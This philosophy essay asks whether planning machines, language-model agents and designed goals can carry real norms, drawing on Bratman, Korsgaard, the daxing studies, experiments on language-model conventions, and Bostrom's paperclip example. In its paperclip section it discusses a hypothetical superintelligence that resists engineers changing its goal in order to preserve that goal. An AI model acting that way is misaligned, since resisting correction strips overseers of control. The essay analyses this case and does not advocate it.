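Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 12 points. The hole is four steps away and needs one tile, which is one step from the hole, so its likely value is 12/(4 + 2) = 2. Then a hole worth 20 points appears ten steps away, with its tile five steps from it, so its likely value is 20/(10 + 10) = 1. The override compares only the scores. If it triggers whenever a new hole is worth at least 6 points more, it triggers here, and the agent does the full calculation and keeps its original goal. A more cautious designer would consider the calculation worthwhile, while a bolder one would raise the threshold to avoid it.

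Kinny and Georgeff found in a similar world that agents did best by never reconsidering when things changed slowly, and by reconsidering constantly when things changed very fast. Cariani looks for a rule that would work outside Tileworld. Comparing how desirable two options are overall would take almost as much work as deciding between them, so he suggests that an agent should reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan is much better in some respect that is very easy to check. If a friend offers the traveller a free lift to London, the price alone is reason enough to reconsider, even before she has worked out whether the car would arrive by noon.

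### What the program shows

These programs show that a machine can meet Bratman's requirements, and that it may need to because, like a person, it has limited time to think. The list stored as a program's "intentions" determines which problems the program works on and which options it ignores, much as the traveller's plan does for her. The label alone doesn't make the items intentions, and this role is better evidence that they are. Cariani points out that for someone building an agent, it hardly matters whether intentions are made of beliefs and desires, as long as they play this distinct role.

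A planner doesn't need intentions of this kind, though. A classical chess program works out each move afresh and keeps no plan between turns, so it can't have inconsistent plans or fail to complete one. The argument from planning therefore doesn't lead directly to Bratman's requirements, which apply to planners that commit themselves in advance.

A chess program can still have a problem like the traveller's switching. Suppose it gives every forced checkmate the same score, however many moves away. At each turn it may choose a quiet move that keeps the checkmate available. It could then go on forever without delivering the checkmate, even though no single move is a mistake by its scoring. Programmers prevent this by giving quicker wins a higher score.

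In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026), Nicholas Shea argues that people who write about AI agents have largely overlooked this kind of problem. On a view like Dennett's, we attribute goals to a system only if its behaviour makes sense as a whole, so any system with goals must be somewhat coherent. But if we look inside a system for states that represent goals, we might find several that constantly undermine one another. Shea therefore thinks that anyone who explains agency by internal representations should also require the system to have ways of keeping its goals and actions consistent. Systems can meet this condition to different degrees.

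Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants her friends' respect. If she holds back one moment and gorges herself the next, she may end up both hungry and embarrassed. Shea thinks the danger increases as a system gets better at pursuing goals, because it has more ways to undo its own work. Engineers will have to design or train AI agents to avoid this.

Even the Sokoban network has a simple mechanism of this sort, since some of its connections let one path suppress another. The network still formed paths without those connections, so a planner can have states that are about outcomes without anything that makes those states fit together.

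### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

A program that fails to meet these requirements will often fail to reach its goal, so they are at least useful standards of correctness. It is harder to say whether they are authoritative norms, which would give a planner a real reason to comply. People often want things that can't all happen, or want an end without wanting the means, and nobody objects. Bratman (2016) himself asks why plans should be different.

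The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates the question of whether someone has a reason for an attitude from the question of whether it fits her other attitudes. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think only the first matters. On their view, if the interview is worth going to, it gives the traveller a reason to book on Wednesday night. If it isn't, perhaps because she has already accepted a better job, she has no reason to book, and going to bed without booking was no mistake. Either way, the fact that booking would make her attitudes coherent gives her no additional reason to do it. Kolodny suggested that anyone who cares about coherence for its own sake is only concerned with "psychic tidiness".

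Terrible plans make the problem clearer. Suppose the traveller is going to London to poison her uncle, and knows that she can't get there without a ticket. If intending an end gives you a reason to take the means, she has a reason to buy the ticket, and she created it simply by deciding to kill him. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think something has gone wrong. The usual reply turns on where the word "ought" goes:

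- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary, you ought to intend the means.
- Wide scope: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary, you intend the means.

Under the wide-scope version, the poisoner can comply by giving up the murder, so it doesn't follow that she ought to buy the ticket. This deals with the simple case but has odd results. For example, she could also comply by persuading herself, against all the evidence, that she can walk to London in time.

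Kieran Setiya raised a further difficulty about intentions that a person can't change. If the poisoner can't give up her intention and can't help believing that she needs the ticket, she can comply with the rule only by buying it, so she again seems to have a reason to buy it. Such cases may be rare in people, but engineers could easily build a delivery robot that can't give up its destination. It would be strange if they could give the robot a better reason to get there just by making its goal harder to delete.

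Bratman defends these rules in two ways. The first is that people who keep their plans coherent and stable generally get more of what they want. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he accepts that this isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why someone should be coherent on an occasion when incoherence would serve them better.

Bratman had described a case that seems similar thirty years earlier. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both still gives him the best chance of hitting one, so it seems sensible to pursue two ends that he knows he can't achieve together. Bratman answered that the player aims at each target without intending to hit it. This preserves the consistency requirement, but only by narrowing what counts as an intention.

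His other defence appeals to self-governance. You govern your own life only if there is a fact about where you stand on the questions you face, and your plans do much to determine that fact. If the traveller intends to buy both the £45 ticket and the £30 dinner, nothing settles what she has decided to do with her money. *Rational Planning Agency* says that the requirements track conditions of self-governance, both at a single time and over time. So if she has a reason to govern her own life, she normally has a reason to keep her plans coherent. Bratman uses this idea to answer Raz, Kolodny and Setiya in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*.

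This is a better answer than tidiness, since most people care about running their own lives. It also handles the poisoner fairly well. She can govern herself just as well by dropping the murder, and if she can't drop it, she isn't governing herself by buying the ticket. But this defence gives a reason to be coherent only to someone who has a reason to govern herself.

Rosie may be in that position. If its plans conflict, there may be no fact about what it has decided, just as with a person. But nothing in the design gives Rosie an interest in running its own life, or any evident reason to want one. Bratman conjectured in 1992 that an AI planner's stability could be judged entirely by results. Engineers would find the habits of reconsidering that work best overall, and a decision would be reasonable if it came from those habits. He thought a theory for people should apply this approach less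 widely, because people can reflect on the case at hand. If he was right, Rosie can be too cautious or too bold, but these are judgements about how well it works, and they give Rosie no reason to do better.

### Why be an agent?

Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid the condition. She argues that the norms of practical reason are constitutive of agency, meaning that following them is part of what it is to act. Someone who says she intends to be in London on Friday, but never settles on any way of getting there and isn't bothered by this, only wishes she could be there and doesn't intend to go. On this view a person needs no separate reason to take the means to her ends, because without some commitment to the means she wouldn't have ends.

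One objection is that nobody could then break the norms, because anyone who did would no longer be acting. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* finds a tension in Korsgaard's norms, because they both describe what agency is and prescribe how agents ought to be. But Korsgaard accepts that agency comes in degrees, so she can say that the traveller who went to bed on Wednesday acted badly and was still an agent.

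In 2006 David Enoch objected that this approach can't produce authority. The rules of chess are constitutive of chess, but they bind only people who have a reason to play. He imagined a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be constitutive of agency. If it can't count as acting unless it tries to be coherent, the shmagent is happy not to count as acting. Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) quotes the shmagent's reply to Korsgaard, who thinks that agents aim to constitute themselves: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?"

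Ferrero answers that agency isn't like chess, because nobody can ask that question from outside agency. People exercise agency in everything they do on purpose, including starting and quitting a game of chess. A chess player can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worth her time, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person deciding whether to kill herself is asking whether there is good enough reason to. If a shmagent really were indifferent to reasons, its speech would be no more of a challenge than a parrot's.

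Enoch also suggested that someone could take part in agency half-heartedly, as people sometimes go through the motions of a game. Ferrero replies that going through the motions is itself intentional. Someone who only pretends to play chess isn't playing chess, but she is still exercising agency by pretending.

In 2011 Enoch responded that it doesn't matter whether anyone can consistently be a shmagent. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the intellect. She may be inconsistent, but if her argument is good, her inconsistency doesn't help the rest of us. Ferrero can fairly reply that Enoch hasn't given such an argument, only a question that nobody can ask from outside agency. But the positive case is still unfinished, because showing that people can't avoid weighing reasons doesn't show that coherence is one of the reasons they should weigh, and Ferrero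 doesn't claim to derive particular norms.

Hille Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* may offer a better reply. Agency could be the source of reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent, just as someone in debt has reasons to pay it back even if she had no reason to get into debt. Korsgaard would then not have to give a reason to be an agent, but she would still have to explain why agency, like debt, brings reasons with it.

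This debate concerns a more demanding kind of agency than planning. Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the capacity to shape what one does by appreciating reasons, and to ask others for reasons and give them. Rosie has nothing like this capacity and can't wonder whether to be an agent, so the argument that nobody can ask that question from outside agency doesn't show that any norm binds Rosie.

A language agent is a harder case because it could easily write out the shmagent's speech. If it is only reciting the words, Ferrero can treat it as he treats the parrot. If it is really asking for a reason, his argument applies to it just as it does to a person, whatever it is made of. Constitutivism is therefore compatible with substrate independence, but a machine would have to do more than plan to gain authoritative norms this way.

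### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, sets a less demanding standard. He argues that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that those that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

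The idea is plausible if, as Davidson originally thought, acting for a reason is being moved by a goal together with a view about how to reach it. Suppose the traveller hears that her train isn't running and takes the coach instead, without first going to the station to check. A system that searches through a model can do the same, because changing the model changes its prediction about the train. A system that has only learned by habit to take the train may have to turn up and fail several times before it stops. The system that searches takes the coach because the coach will get there by noon, which is also the traveller's reason.

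But a system can act for a reason in this sense without the reason being a good one, as the poisoner does when she buys her ticket. Butlin describes more than a standard that an onlooker could apply, because the link between means and end affects what the system does. It still isn't an authoritative norm, because the system might be pursuing something worthless.

On the coach, the traveller might wonder whether she wants the job and decide that she was wrong to want it. A system that only searches forward for reward could find that going to London was a poor way to get the reward, but it has no way to assess whether the reward was worth getting.

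## Children correcting a puppet: norms that people share and enforce

If the traveller who had second thoughts on the coach skips the interview and goes home, the cousin she had arranged to meet will have a complaint that Bratman's requirements don't explain. People also hold one another to rules, and seem to start doing so around age three.

### A game called daxing

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught young children an invented game called daxing. The player fits a stick into a small piece of wood to make a bat, then uses it to push a block across a board and into a gutter. An experimenter demonstrated the game and also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, which she treated as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a second experimenter brought in a puppet called Max, who said he was going to dax and then tipped the board.

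In the control condition, the experimenter demonstrated both actions without naming either or treating either as a mistake. Max said he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board in the same way. A child who disliked tipping would have objected in both conditions.

The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds, and each child saw both conditions twice, with different games. They called a protest normative if the child used words about how the game should go ("It does not go like this!") and imperative if the child only told Max what to do ("Take the stick!"). The three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping was a mistake than when it wasn't. The two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers also counted imperative protests.

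In a second experiment, 24 other three-year-olds learned a game in which they rolled one block as a die to find out whether they could put another through a hole in a wall. Max then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. The only difference between the conditions was whether he had announced that he would dax too or build instead. The children protested far more often when he had said he would dax. Another 24 two-year-olds showed a similar pattern with a simpler game, though they hardly ever used normative language.

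Some of the silent children may have noticed the mistake and been too shy to mention it. Children who had corrected Max's clumsiness during a warm-up were more likely to protest later. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, where the wrongdoer was a real adult, 16 of 46 children protested, but 17 of the other 30 looked uneasy or angry.

### What the protests might mean

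Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) think such protests show that children understand norms as agent-neutral, meaning that a rule applies to anyone who plays and not just to the child who learned it. The protests also matter because Max's mistake does not harm the child. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that people who follow a rule may only want to avoid punishment, whereas someone who enforces an arbitrary rule when breaking it doesn't affect her seems to care about how her group does things.

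Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, point out that other things about Max might have bothered the children. He disobeyed an adult, may have seemed to need help, and said he would do one thing but did another.

To find out how much this last mismatch matters, the researchers used a rule children already knew. Thirty-seven children aged three to five watched toy figures at a pedestrian crossing. When a figure crossed on a red light, only five children (14%) said anything. When a figure said it would cross the road but walked across a yard instead, about 40% spoke up, although it had broken no traffic rule. The toy figures themselves didn't make children reluctant to speak up. When the researchers acted out daxing with similar figures, 15 of 32 children (47%) made a normative protest, about the rate they estimate for the original study.

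The mismatch therefore probably explains some of the original protests, but not all protests of this kind. In another experiment that Brandl and colleagues review, three-year-olds objected when a puppet tore up another puppet's drawing, even though it had said it would do exactly that. The mismatch may also involve a norm of its own. Perhaps the children thought that Max ought to do what he had said, as the traveller's cousin would.

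Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, suggests that the children needn't have understood any rule. They may have found Max's behaviour unpleasant because it was unexpected, and learned from experience that words like "no" and "must" make people stop. Heyes proposes testing this by making the wrong action as familiar as the right one, or by first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. The second daxing experiment counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because Max did the same familiar thing with the blocks in both conditions. Heyes could answer that Max's announcement led the children to expect daxing, but then the explanation again depends on the mismatch between what Max said and what he did.

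*Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, by Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, avoids this problem by using real children in place of the puppet. The researchers taught 376 children aged five to eight, from eight societies, to sort objects either by colour or by shape. Observers then watched other children play, and intervened about three and a half times as often when the player had learned the other rule as when the player had learned the same one. Children in Leipzig intervened least and children from a recently settled hunter-gatherer group in Namibia intervened most, although the researchers had expected the Namibian group to intervene least. In the five rural societies, children who spoke up mostly gave orders, while those in the three cities mentioned the rule about as often as they gave orders. A study that counted only normative vocabulary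 would therefore have missed much of the enforcement.

Children don't apply every norm to everyone. Brandl and colleagues describe a study in which three-year-olds enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but objected to harmful behaviour by anyone. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different doubt, that the rules of a game only define the game and aren't social norms. On this view, Max has merely failed to dax, which nobody has forbidden. But some children told him what he had to do, when "That isn't daxing" would have been enough to correct his choice of word.

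If Rakoczy and colleagues are right, these children apply a rule to someone else and expect him to accept the correction. Planning alone doesn't provide this ability, though it can let a planner find out that its own plan has failed. As the children get older, they will also give reasons for their rules and ask other people for their reasons.

### Chimpanzees, thieves and grass in the ear

Chimpanzees will punish a thief who takes their own food. But *Human and nonhuman norms* (Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra, 2024) reports that researchers haven't been able to get them to punish a thief who takes another's food in the laboratory. The chimpanzees there could collapse a tray to keep the thief from the stolen food. In the largest observational study of such punishment, outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 cases, according to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*. High-ranking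 chimpanzees do sometimes break up fights, perhaps because they can do so at little risk.

Monkeys also protest. A capuchin that gets cucumber while its partner gets a grape may throw the cucumber at the experimenter. It may be objecting to unfairness, or only to worse treatment than it expected. Either way, it is protesting its own treatment, whereas a child who tells Max how daxing goes is correcting someone else's mistake.

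However, punishing on someone else's behalf isn't a reliable sign of understanding norms. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, and a male will chase his female partner if she eats the larger fish's mucus instead, but few people would conclude that cleaner fish understand norms better than chimpanzees do.

In *Do Apes Have Social Norms?*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that humans and other primates differ in degree and not in kind. On her account, the basic requirements are recognising other agents, distinguishing one's own group from outsiders, and having emotions that evaluate what others do. *In search of animal normativity*, a later paper she co-wrote with Westra, Fitzpatrick and others, sets psychology aside at first. It observes that theorists disagree about which mental capacities norms require, so nobody can say what would count as evidence of norms in an animal. It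 recommends looking for normative regularities, each "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community".

Chimpanzees in one group took to wearing grass in their ears. If they were only copying one another, this was a fashion. It would be a normative regularity if other chimpanzees kept it going by how they reacted, perhaps by grooming the wearers more.

Heyes accepts that animals could have norms in this sense. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, she gives the example of vervet monkeys that adopt a new group's food preferences because the others reward them for it. She calls this implicit normativity, and thinks explicit normativity, which involves representing what others expect, requires language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) reports that philosophers are increasingly open to the idea of animal norms, but lists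 several, including Christine Korsgaard, who still think morality sets humans apart.

### What a lone planner might lack

Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers who studied daxing, traces human norms to shared intentionality, the ability to form goals and intentions with other people. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each understands the other's part, and either can complain if the other lets go. Westra and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that children first understand the roles in a shared activity and later understand what "we", as a group, demand of one another.

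In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello orders agents by how they control their behaviour. Lizards pursue goals. Squirrels also imagine what their actions would lead to before choosing one. Great apes can also work out why things happen and reconsider their decisions. Only humans regulate themselves by standards they share with others, and Tomasello calls them socially normative agents for this reason. On this account, a lone planner is subject to a lesser kind of norm, because it has goals and can fail to reach them. A machine could in principle be subject to the full kind, but only if it formed joint goals with others rather than just working alongside them.

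It is hard to tell whether an agent has made a commitment to a partner. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes two bonobos that stopped grooming to investigate a noise, then resumed grooming in the same roles. They may have felt committed to each other, or they may just have enjoyed grooming. To tell the difference, researchers usually look for a partner who carries on even when this puts her at a disadvantage, which would be a good test for machines too.

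Robert Brandom goes much further than Tomasello. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that only participants in a certain social practice have concepts. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and a thermostat responds reliably to cold. Brandom denies that either has a concept, because neither grasps what follows from its response. Someone who calls a ball red commits herself to its being coloured, and loses any entitlement to call it green all over. In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, other people keep track of her commitments and entitlements, and she keeps track of theirs.

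The daxing experiments fit this account well. When Max announces that he is going to dax, he takes on a commitment and the children hold him to it, but they have nothing to hold him to when he announces that he is going to build. So the mismatch that Brandl and colleagues treat as a rival explanation is close to what Brandom regards as the source of norms.

Brandom's view is a serious challenge to the argument from planning, because it denies that a lone planner has even correct or incorrect beliefs of its own. On this view, describing a rat as believing that there is chocolate round the corner depends on our own scorekeeping. Like Kripke, Brandom thinks that an individual's behaviour alone doesn't settle which of its responses are mistakes. But a community's behaviour is also finite and includes mistakes, so it isn't clear why adding more individuals should settle this. And if a rat's brain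 traced a path through a wall, the path would be wrong whether or not anyone was keeping score. Brandom is more convincing about what it takes to have the concept of red than about what it takes for a state to be about something.

His condition doesn't exclude machines in principle, since it concerns what participants do, not what they are made of. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses the condition to argue that language models don't qualify, however capable they become, because only humans judge whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences. To qualify, a system would need a position in which others could challenge and penalise it, and no test of its abilities could show that it had one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

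This makes having norms depend too much on circumstances. A castaway planning her escape from an island answers to nobody, but she still has her concepts. Brandom can say that she learned them among other people. A language model also learned its words from people, though, so Fenoglio needs another way to distinguish the castaway from the model. The most plausible difference is that the castaway could answer for what she said if somebody turned up, but a machine might have that ability too.

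Korsgaard, whose 1996 book has the same title as the daxing paper, locates the difference within the individual. A thirsty dog that sees water drinks it, but a thirsty person can step back from her impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to drink, perhaps because she has to fast before an operation in the morning. Once she can ask this, wanting the water no longer settles whether she should drink, and she needs a principle for deciding what counts as a reason.

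Korsgaard would allow that the dog can succeed or fail, so she too grants a lesser kind of norm to a planner that can't reflect. A solitary agent can still pass the test, since the castaway can ask whether she ought to drink the last of the water. In principle, a language agent could also pass by asking itself whether something is a good reason, as long as the answer affected what it did.

In *Mind and Value*, Heal describes a kind of "ought" that requires neither other people nor reflection. If things matter to a creature and one action would best promote them, then from the creature's point of view it ought to take that action. In this sense, a cat that wants to be warm ought to move into the sun. Heal contrasts this with the rule that people should wear sombre clothes to a funeral, which someone can acknowledge without caring about it.

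The rule for daxing is like the rule for funerals. The children hold Max to it, but he could still ask why it should matter to him. So enforcement alone doesn't turn a standard of correctness into an authoritative norm. The cat may have a better reason to move into the sun than Max has to use the bat, if things really matter to the cat.

### Language models that settle on a name

A group of machines might maintain a norm even if none of them understood it as a rule. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, adapt the approach of Westra and colleagues to investigate this. They think that researchers who look only for human mental capacities would miss any norms that language models maintain in some other way. Their definition has three parts, each with a test:

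- Regularity: the members of a group behave alike. Researchers check whether their behaviour becomes less varied.
- Social maintenance: the members' reactions to one another keep the regularity going. This requires that they can affect one another, that they act as if something is at stake for them, and that others can affect that stake. Researchers remove the means of affecting it and see whether the regularity disappears. A regularity that outlasts its enforcement still counts if the same community enforced it earlier.
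- Multiple equilibria: similar groups can settle on different behaviour. Researchers run the system many times and see whether the outcome varies.

Animals that all drink from the only waterhole fail the test of social maintenance, because the landscape explains their behavior. Financial firms racing to trade faster than their rivals pass it, because each firm's speed cuts the others' profits. But they fail the test of multiple equilibria, because every such market moves toward the highest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this second case social scaffolding.

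Pricing algorithms come closer to sharing and enforcing a norm. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied from run to run. The punishment resembles a chimpanzee punishing a thief who took its own food, because the algorithms that retaliate are the ones harmed by the price cut.

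Anagnou and Salge then apply their definition to two experiments with language models. In one, Zhu and colleagues asked a model a question it could answer correctly by itself, but first showed it the same wrong answer from several other participants. The model often gave the wrong answer too. Anagnou and Salge don't count this as a norm, because the other participants were just lines of text and couldn't react to the model.

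They do think the model may have an "emulated stake", meaning that it acts as though fitting in matters to it because it learned from the writing of people who cared about fitting in. Bito and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. For example, models conformed more when a vote was public or when they would have to keep working with the same colleagues.

The other experiment, by Ashery and colleagues, is a naming game. The researchers repeatedly paired off agents from a group of 24, and each agent picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds. The groups still reliably settled on a single name, which varied between runs, and this shared choice is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition.

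A version with only two names shows why either can win. If a share *p* of the group uses name A, an agent can expect to score

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50

by choosing A, and

100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*

by choosing B. A is the better choice whenever *p* is more than one half. If 60% of the group uses A, for example, choosing A is worth 40 points on average and choosing B only 10. Whichever name gets ahead therefore tends to stay ahead.

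Flint and colleagues found that group size also matters. Interaction can strengthen a model's slight preference for one word, reverse it, or create a preference where there was none. In a small group, chance can put either word ahead. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Above the threshold, the convention fails the test of multiple equilibria, so Anagnou and Salge classify it as social scaffolding instead of a norm.

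This result is odd because an agent that used the other word would lose just as many points in the large group as in the small one. The test also misclassifies some human norms. Most societies prohibit killing, but if similar societies always arrived at that prohibition, the test would not count it as a norm. The test is better at identifying arbitrary conventions, such as how to dax, than norms in general.

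The agents in the naming game share a convention, but they don't enforce it as the children enforce the rules of daxing. When an agent picks an unusual name, its partner loses points only because the experimenters set the scoring that way. The partner doesn't object, and no other agent steps in. The agents help to keep their standard in place, but nothing suggests that they treat it as binding on anyone.

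Some simulations come closer to norms that agents share and enforce. Horiguchi and colleagues set up a game in which agents could punish cheats and also punish agents that let cheats go. In two of ten runs with prompts that made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated, and others punished those who punished cheating, apparently because they saw it as disruptive. These agents do hold one another to a standard, but the experimenters had built in a reason to do well by having successful strategies spread to the next generation.

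A closer equivalent of the daxing experiment would let a group of models settle on a convention without being scored, then have one of them watch another break it in a way that does not harm the observer. If the observer objected, it might only be writing what people usually write in such situations. Anagnou and Salge recommend measuring what agents do rather than what they say, because a model may apologise and promise to change without changing its behaviour.

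If the models changed their behaviour when corrected and then corrected others, it would be hard to dismiss this just because they learned to do it from human writing. Children also learn from other people. Heyes cites evidence that the more often parents use verbs like "must" and "should", the more often their children do.

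## A paperclip-making machine: whether designed goals are arbitrary

Children get most of their norms from parents and teachers, and nobody concludes that these aren't really their own. But when engineers give a machine its goal, many people conclude that the goal is arbitrary and that the machine can't really succeed or fail at it. The usual example is a machine that plans brilliantly and whose only goal is to make paperclips.

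### Paperclips and pebbles

Bostrom (2003) used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to discuss superintelligence, meaning a mind much better than any human's at almost everything. In the example, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the machine's goal system, so its one ultimate aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the earth into paperclip factories, then starts doing the same to the rest of space.

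The machine would also resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Suppose it expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps the goal, and only a thousand if it lets the engineers change the goal to making staples. It compares the two futures by the number of paperclips, because it cares about nothing else, so it keeps the goal. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a machine that starts out caring about people, which would have reason to make sure it kept caring about them.

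In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom generalised the example into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. There are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

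In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky (2008) tells a story about creatures whose lives revolve around making correct heaps of pebbles. They agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct but can't say why. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more like it, until later generations realised that 91 was wrong and scattered them. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1957 until a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

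Readers can work out that a heap is correct if its number is prime, though the creatures never do. Neither Biko's 91 (7 × 13) nor 1957 (19 × 103) is prime. Some cynics among the creatures, the Heap Relativists, say that only fashion makes 91 incorrect. Most of the others are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see which heaps were correct. They think that even a machine Biko had built to make heaps of 91 would have noticed the error and rewritten its own goal.

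Biko's heaps failed by a standard that he and his people already cared about, although none of them could have stated it, so the relativists are wrong about him. The others are wrong about his machine, which would know that 91 is 7 × 13 and keep making heaps of 91, because it had never cared about primes. The mistake would be Biko's, just as the minus sign in a chess program's scoring rule is the programmer's mistake.

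A critic of planning machines can therefore accept that the paperclip machine has states about wire and factories, that these states can be wrong, and that its plans can fail, but still object to the standard that defines failure. For the critic, a surgeon losing a patient is a failure that matters, whereas a machine running out of wire only leaves the world short of a specification that somebody wrote. Bostrom calls the machine's goal "completely arbitrary". If that person had written "staples", the same machine would have planned for staples in the same way, and a warehouse full of paperclips would have been the failure.

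This objection treats three complaints as one: that the goal could have been different, that it belongs to the designer, and that nothing justifies it. One can be true when another is false. A woman's native language could easily have been different, but it is still her own. A salesman's monthly target belongs to his manager, but the manager may have good reasons for setting it.

### The goal could have been different

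Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that human values could have been very different too. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Natural selection would have favoured creatures inclined to think so, since a creature that took danger as a reason to come closer would have left few descendants.

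Street thinks natural selection shaped an unreflective feeling, which we share with other animals, that some situations call for certain responses. She thinks this feeling is more basic than people's moral opinions, which depend a great deal on culture and argument, and she doesn't claim that those opinions are inherited. People can reject what they feel, but if their feelings had been very different, the opinions they reach after reflection would have been different too.

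Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If people had evolved like lions, a man might feel that he ought to kill a stepchild, and the mother might not blame him. If people had evolved like social insects, a woman might see her own survival as good only when it helped the community. So if goals were arbitrary just because they could have been different, human goals would be arbitrary too.

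Human ends are harder to change than the paperclip machine's. No single alteration could make a mother love staples instead of her children. This is because people have many closely connected ends, not because they had no designer. Bostrom says that people have so many competing drives and ideals that they may have no top goal. A machine could be built the same way, with no single line of code that sets its goals. A designed goal may also be less accidental than an evolved one, because a designer usually has some reason for choosing one goal over another, and natural selection never did.

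Street mainly argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, or are reasons for action, regardless of anyone's attitudes. She argues that realists have to explain how truths about value relate to the natural selection that shaped our values, and that both of their options are bad.

1. They can say there is no relation. Then selection has pushed people in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, like a boat bound for Bermuda that drifts wherever the wind takes it. Reflection can't correct the course, because people can only test some of their values against others, and all of them have the same history.
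2. They can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth about value. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. To explain why it paid to notice fires, we have to mention that there were fires and that they burned people. To explain why it paid to believe in returning favours, we need only say that people who believed in it returned favours and gained from cooperating. It makes no difference whether the belief was true.

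Street concludes that nothing was valuable until there were creatures that valued things, and that what someone has reason to do depends on her own evaluative attitudes. On one version of this view, it depends on which of her judgements would survive if she thought them all through and made them consistent, so she can be mistaken. Biko's followers were mistaken about 91 in this way, since their other judgements about heaps counted against their judgement about 91.

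On a view like this, a machine that values paperclips has reasons to make them that are as real as a mother's reasons to feed her children, even if somebody designed the machine. But it must actually value something to have those reasons. For Street, even a chimpanzee's primitive valuing involves experiencing something as called for, and having a number to maximise may not be enough for that.

Realists have replied to both options in the dilemma. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the second option and argues that the main objections to it fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that one option or the other is acceptable, depending on whether a certain claim about value is true, so evolution poses no new problem for realists.

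Selection could have led people to the truth without anyone detecting it. Suppose pain really is bad for whoever feels it. Selection made animals want their pain to stop because injuries are dangerous, not because pain is bad. They would still have ended up wanting something they had reason to want.

But the pebble-sorters could say the same. If prime heaps really are correct, then whatever accident made these creatures love prime heaps also led them to the truth. So the realist needs a reason to start from the belief that pain is bad rather than the belief that prime heaps are correct. Most of us think the badness of pain is about as obvious as anything could be, but the pebble-sorters find it just as obvious that a heap of 13 pebbles is correct.

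Street says her argument would work for any cause with a large enough influence on what someone values, and an AI system's training is such a cause. The machine might even have an advantage over us, because engineers who give it a goal they think is good are at least trying to get the truth about value right, and natural selection involves no such attempt. But their success depends on their own judgement, which natural selection has shaped in the way Street describes.

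### Whose goal it is

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense. They are distinct from their surroundings, do things by themselves, and act according to a goal. But Popa argues that the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system. Animals have the goals of surviving and reproducing, even if they can't represent them, and human adults can set their own goals, but an AI system can set only sub-goals.

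Popa's main example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. It might learn to recognise a warning sign that its designers didn't specify and suggest a helpline. It would then have adopted a sub-goal, but the aim of getting people help when they need it would still be the designers'. Popa would say the same of artificial organisms that had offspring, because they would be reproducing to serve a research project.

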